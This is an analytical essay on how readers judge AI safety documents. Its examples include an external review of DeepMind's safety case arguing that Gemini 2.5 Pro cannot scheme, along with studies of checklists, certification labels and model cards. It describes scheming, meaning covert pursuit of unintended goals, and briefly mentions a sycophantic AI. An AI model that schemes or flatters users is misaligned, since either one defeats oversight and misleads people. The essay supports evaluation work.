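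The test would need to be fairly large. Suppose readers without a checklist accept 80% of sound reports and 60% of flawed ones, and a checklist cuts acceptance of flawed reports to 40% without changing acceptance of sound ones. If each person judged one report, researchers would need about 630 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Some experiments on AI labels have had more participants.

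### Six specialists and one safety case

The most detailed account of people reading an AI safety document is *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). In the safety case, published in 2025, Google DeepMind argues that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind reasons that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and where it is running. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for both abilities and concluded that the model did not have the combination.

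Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four months of full-time work in total. They had backgrounds in fields such as safety engineering, machine learning and AI governance, so they do not count as non-experts, although some had never worked on a safety case.

The team first studied Assurance 2.0, a method for building and challenging safety cases. Part of the method is looking for defeaters, which are specific doubts that would undermine a step in the argument if true. Each member then read the safety case alone and wrote down any concerns. After that, the team applied the method step by step.

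### The first reading and the structured one

Once they pooled their notes from the first reading, the members had identified many of the problems that the team later described in detail. They could already see that the safety case was incomplete. Members with more experience of AI and safety engineering noticed more. The paper gives no figures for this, and the team had only six members, but the pattern fits the prediction that a structured aid's usefulness depends on what its user knows.

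However, the team had studied the method only a week earlier. That may have helped members notice the problems, or they may have noticed them anyway because they were specialists. Nobody read the safety case without learning the method first, so we can't tell which from the review.

The structured stage produced more precise objections. The table lists some of them, with a guess at what a reader would need in order to find each one.

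| What the team did | Fault it found in the argument | What a reader would need |
|---|---|---|
| Compared the main claim with the text | The claim covers any severe harm from a misaligned model, but the argument is only about scheming | Careful reading |
| Looked for definitions | The paper doesn't define "severe harm" or specify which teams would use the model | Careful reading |
| Read the cited sources | They don't establish how much situational awareness a model would need to cause severe harm | Ability to follow technical papers |
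| Compared the tests with each other | Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness are variations on one pattern | Understanding of the tests |
| Looked for counterexamples | People under ordinary oversight have caused severe harm without any stealth | Knowledge of past accidents |

One of the team's examples for the last row was the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers. For the fourth row, the team estimated that the 11 tests amounted to about three distinct ones. Counting them as 11 would be the same mistake as treating five checklist answers as independent when they all depend on one piece of knowledge.

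A non-expert could probably have found the first two faults with a short list of questions. The team's check of the argument's logic produced 20 defeaters, ten of which DeepMind had already noted in its own paper. A non-expert could find those ten just by reading that paper, but would have much more trouble telling which ones were serious.

During the structured stage, the team also failed to follow up a few significant points from its first notes, which it found when it went back to them at the end. For example, the safety case covers whether the model is able to scheme but not whether it tends to, and it treats the ability as something a model either has or lacks. It also leaves unclear whether the argument rests on the model's inability or on human oversight. An official using a checklist could guard against overlooking such points by writing down doubts before opening the list and returning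 to them afterwards.

### Which steps were worth the time

The team recommends that reviewers assess the risks themselves before reading the developer's assessment, and that they work alone before meeting as a group, so that they don't adopt someone else's view too early. The team also wrote three "counter-cases", or arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. It found these useful for identifying new doubts and for connecting existing ones into an argument that DeepMind could answer.

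Formally weighing the evidence was less useful. For each claim, two members asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. Analysts ask a similar question when they fill in an ACH table. The two members answered in words, on a five-step scale from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", because numerical estimates would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped.

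They concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that the model is not very stealthy on DeepMind's tests, but only weakly supported the claim that it is not stealthy enough to matter in real use. The two members valued the exercise for making them look at the evidence from different angles, but the paper says "the outputs were not directly useful". A reader could have reached much the same verdict by asking the Stanford HAI guide's question of whether the claim is broader than the test.

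The team concludes that the method enabled it to find important problems. This is weak evidence for the method because the structured stage took much longer than the first reading, and six specialists with several more weeks would probably have found more problems by any method. Robin Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, also co-created Assurance 2.0. A fairer comparison would give two similar teams the same number of hours, with only one team using the method.

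The review also can't show whether the method makes readers more accurate or only more skeptical. The team set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to counter the developer's bias, and had no sound safety case for comparison. It also argued that tests of a model's behavior can't by themselves justify a deployment that could cause severe harm. That may be right, but a reader who applied this rule would reject every safety case that relied only on such tests, however good the tests were. The team says the gaps it found exist across the whole field. If so, its standard may have the same weakness as PROBAST, which rates nearly every prediction model as high risk.

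The standard may also have been too strict for this document. The team judged the safety case as support for a decision to deploy the model, but could not tell whether DeepMind had used it that way or meant it only as research.

Few agencies could spend four months of specialists' time on each document, but they may not need to. The team writes that if it had been in closer contact with DeepMind, it could have quickly rejected the case on grounds it found very early, then asked for the missing information. An official who only has to decide whether to ask a company for more information might therefore get most of the benefit from a first reading and a short list of questions.

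### How safety engineers decide what to believe

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. An assurance case is like a safety case but can also concern other qualities, such as security. The most common ways of gaining confidence were having others review the case, looking for defeaters, and comparing the case against a checklist. The interviewees preferred qualitative methods to quantitative ones. They also mentioned obstacles, such as extra work, poor guidance and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted.

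The interviews show that people who write and review such cases are already familiar with checklists, but they don't show that checklists work. The researchers recruited the engineers through their own professional networks, so the sample may not be typical.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) list possible defeaters for arguments that an AI system cannot help people carry out cyberattacks. Like the list of diagnoses in the Berlin experiment, this checklist would probably help most when it includes the actual fault. Barrett and colleagues also recommend that people outside the company help search for defeaters, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

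They also tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in a whole argument. They took a small part of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold for the conclusion to follow. If the components are independent and each is 99.3% likely to hold, the chance that all seven do is

0.993⁷ = 0.95

If a conclusion depends on seven independent components, a reader has to be 99.3% sure of each one to be 95% sure of the conclusion. If the reader is only 95% sure of each, confidence in the conclusion falls to 70%. With 50 components, the reader would need to be about 99.9% sure of each to be 95% sure of the conclusion.

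Nobody could honestly claim that much certainty about most statements in an AI safety case, especially statements about the future. An official who scored reports this way would reject almost all of them. Barrett and colleagues point out that the figures could improve if several different arguments supported a claim. Two independent arguments that are each 90% likely to be right would both fail only 1% of the time. But two arguments about the same model often depend on the same tests, in which case the second adds much less.

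Earlier work described by Diemert and colleagues also gives reason to doubt such calculations in general. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway tried to reproduce published examples of numerical methods for assessing confidence. They had little success, and some of the methods gave implausible results. Barrett and colleagues themselves found it hard to put numbers on confidence, but they think the attempt can improve a safety case. The two DeepMind reviewers who weighed the evidence had a similar experience.

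### When recorded doubts increase confidence

Readers may trust a safety case more when it lists its own weaknesses, because it looks more honest. Diemert and colleagues describe two views of whether they should. One is that resolving a doubt only restores the confidence the argument deserved before anyone raised the doubt. The other is that the argument now deserves more confidence than before, because someone looked for a problem and dealt with it.

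The second view makes sense when people have searched seriously for faults. A bridge that engineers have tried hard to find fault with is more likely to be sound than one nobody has examined. But developers can easily inflate the credit. One proposed score is the fraction of recorded doubts that the developer has resolved. A company that has resolved three of four serious doubts scores 3 out of 4. If it then adds and resolves 16 trivial doubts, it scores 19 out of 20, although the fourth serious doubt remains and the system is no safer.

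Counting only the unresolved doubts creates a different problem, because it can penalize a company for disclosing weaknesses. The DeepMind reviewers held that the remaining risk can't be accepted while a safety case has unresolved defeaters. DeepMind itself had published ten of the 20 defeaters they listed. A company that had not disclosed the same weaknesses would have done better under that rule, at least with readers who couldn't find them without help.

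Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, warn that poor records of how people find and resolve doubts could help companies game an audit and project false confidence. They propose recording each doubt on a standard card that covers who raised it and how, why it matters, how severe it is, what the developer did about it and what risk remains. A reader could use the card to tell a serious doubt from a trivial one, if whoever filled it in was honest and competent. Gohar and colleagues based the card on 46 earlier papers and tried it on two systems, but left user studies for later.

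### The Nimrod safety case

The loss of a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft is a clear example of the danger of relying on a finished safety case. In September 2006, the aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The fleet had a recent safety case, written mainly by the manufacturer, BAE Systems.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the safety case had become a paperwork exercise. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years. The document left many hazards open or unclassified and failed to deal with the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The Ministry of Defence accepted it, and a second company that was supposed to give independent advice did not prevent this.

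The Nimrod safety case had a structured argument, a list of hazards and an outside adviser, so a simple checklist of whether these existed would have counted in its favor. A better question would have been "Which hazards are still open, and why?", which an official could have asked without knowing much about fuel systems.

A single accident can't show how often safety cases fail in this way. Haddon-Cave also knew the accident had happened, so the faults were easier for him to see than for anyone reading the document in 2005.

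Such documents are hard to read, even for people who take the task seriously. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) mention in *LLMs as Judges* that an air traffic control safety case can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers may have to extract the argument from the text before they can assess it, and some check only the presentation.

The standard review procedure that Yu and colleagues describe has four stages: understand the argument, check that it follows the rules of the notation, check that it is stated fully enough, and then criticize it. Only the last stage tests whether the argument is right, so a reader who runs out of time may never reach that test. An agency with little time might do better to ask its reviewers for their most serious objection early on.

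### Labels and explanations

Most people will never read a safety case, but they may see a label on a product that has passed an audit. Scharowski and colleagues (2023), in *Certification labels for trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people and found that such labels can significantly increase trust in AI and willingness to use it, for both minor and important decisions. *Beyond Black Boxes* also found that labels increase AI adoption by increasing trust. Greater trust improves judgment only if the labeled systems really are better.

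Other studies have found smaller effects or none. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites one study in which certification labels had no effect and another suggesting that they increase trust only in systems people don't already find trustworthy.

In an experiment in OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Certification at first made them more trusting and less vigilant, but these effects faded once they had used the system. That is reassuring for products people can try themselves, but a regulator who has to decide before a model's release, or a judge who never uses the model, may have little besides the certificate to rely on.

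Warnings don't necessarily change behavior either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people, some of whom saw a label before getting advice from a sycophantic AI system, one that tends to agree with its users. A label that only identified the system as AI had no detectable effect. Labels that disclosed the sycophancy or its effects slightly reduced several kinds of trust, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had little effect on how much the advice influenced people. Similarly, mock jurors rated weak evidence lower but did not change their verdicts.

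The conditions in that experiment differed only in the label, so it can't show whether people would have become just as suspicious of a system that didn't deserve the warning.

Explanations tend to make people feel they understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), 128 people looked at charts meant to show how an AI system had reached its results, with or without an explanation written by a language model. On a five-point scale, the explanation increased their sense of understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and their trust from 3.76 to 4.01. These ratings measure how people felt, and a fluent but wrong explanation might also have raised them. A company's account of its own safety tests could similarly increase an official's sense of understanding and trust.

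### Model cards

A model card is closer to a safety report than a label is, because it describes what a model is for, how it did in tests and what its limits are. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analyzed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Only 44% of the models on the site had a card, but those models accounted for more than 90% of downloads. The developers of popular models may be more likely to write cards, so this doesn't show that cards persuade people to use a model. To test for an effect, the researchers added detailed cards to some models and measured whether use increased. They call the results preliminary and recommend larger randomized studies. Even a clear increase in use would not show that people had chosen better models.

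Model cards are also hard for non-experts to use. One person interviewed for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) said that people without machine learning training may not know what to look for or which questions to ask, and suggested that prompts could help, which is the argument for a checklist. Another said that a standard card looked more like the summary of an academic paper than a general account of the model. A checklist might help non-experts find the relevant part of such a card, but not understand what a test score on it means.

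### Whether trust follows quality

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) compared people's trust in an AI system with the system's performance, to find out whether the trust was deserved. In the study, 418 people in the United Kingdom saw the system's assessments of photos of skin lesions. Each assessment came with a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for how reliable the assessment was, and a map of the areas that had influenced it.

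Before starting, five groups of participants received different information about the system. One group saw no examples, one saw high-confidence assessments, one saw low-confidence assessments, and one saw both kinds. The fifth group saw both kinds and also learned that rotating or blurring a photo could greatly change the result. The difference between the groups resembles that between a thin model card and one that discloses a serious weakness.

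Each participant then received one of five sets of 15 assessments. The sets differed in how often the system was right. Participants rated their trust in each assessment from 0 to 100 and estimated its accuracy, and those with the best estimates earned a bonus.

The examples made almost no difference, whether they showed the system at its best or its worst. People who learned about the weakness gave different ratings from those who saw no examples, but the size and consistency of the difference depended on how the researchers measured it. Participants also did not become better calibrated over the 15 assessments.

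Participants rated their trust at 70 on average, close to the share of assessments that were correct. Ventura and colleagues warn that this match may be a coincidence. It is also weak evidence of sensitivity, because someone who rated every assessment 70 would produce the same average without distinguishing good assessments from bad ones. Participants' ratings of trust and accuracy had a correlation of 0.87, which suggests they hardly distinguished between the two.

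Ventura and colleagues think which cases people saw mattered more than what information they received beforehand. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how far people's trust was from the system's actual performance, while the information explained about 3%. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed differences in quality.

Much of that 31% has a simpler explanation. Suppose everyone gives a trust rating of 70, whatever they see. If the system is right 70% of the time in one set of cases and 50% in another, people who see the first set are perfectly calibrated and people who see the second are off by 20 points. The set of cases then explains all of the variation in calibration, even though it didn't affect anyone's rating. The trust ratings are a better measure of whether people noticed a difference, and the set of cases explained only about 6% of the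 variation in those.

Participants could compare the photo, the scores and the map, but they also never learned which assessments were correct, so they could not tell when they had trusted a wrong answer. Most people who read AI safety reports are in the same position. An agency could give its officials some of the missing feedback by having them practice on a mix of older reports, some that have held up and some in which someone has since found an error.
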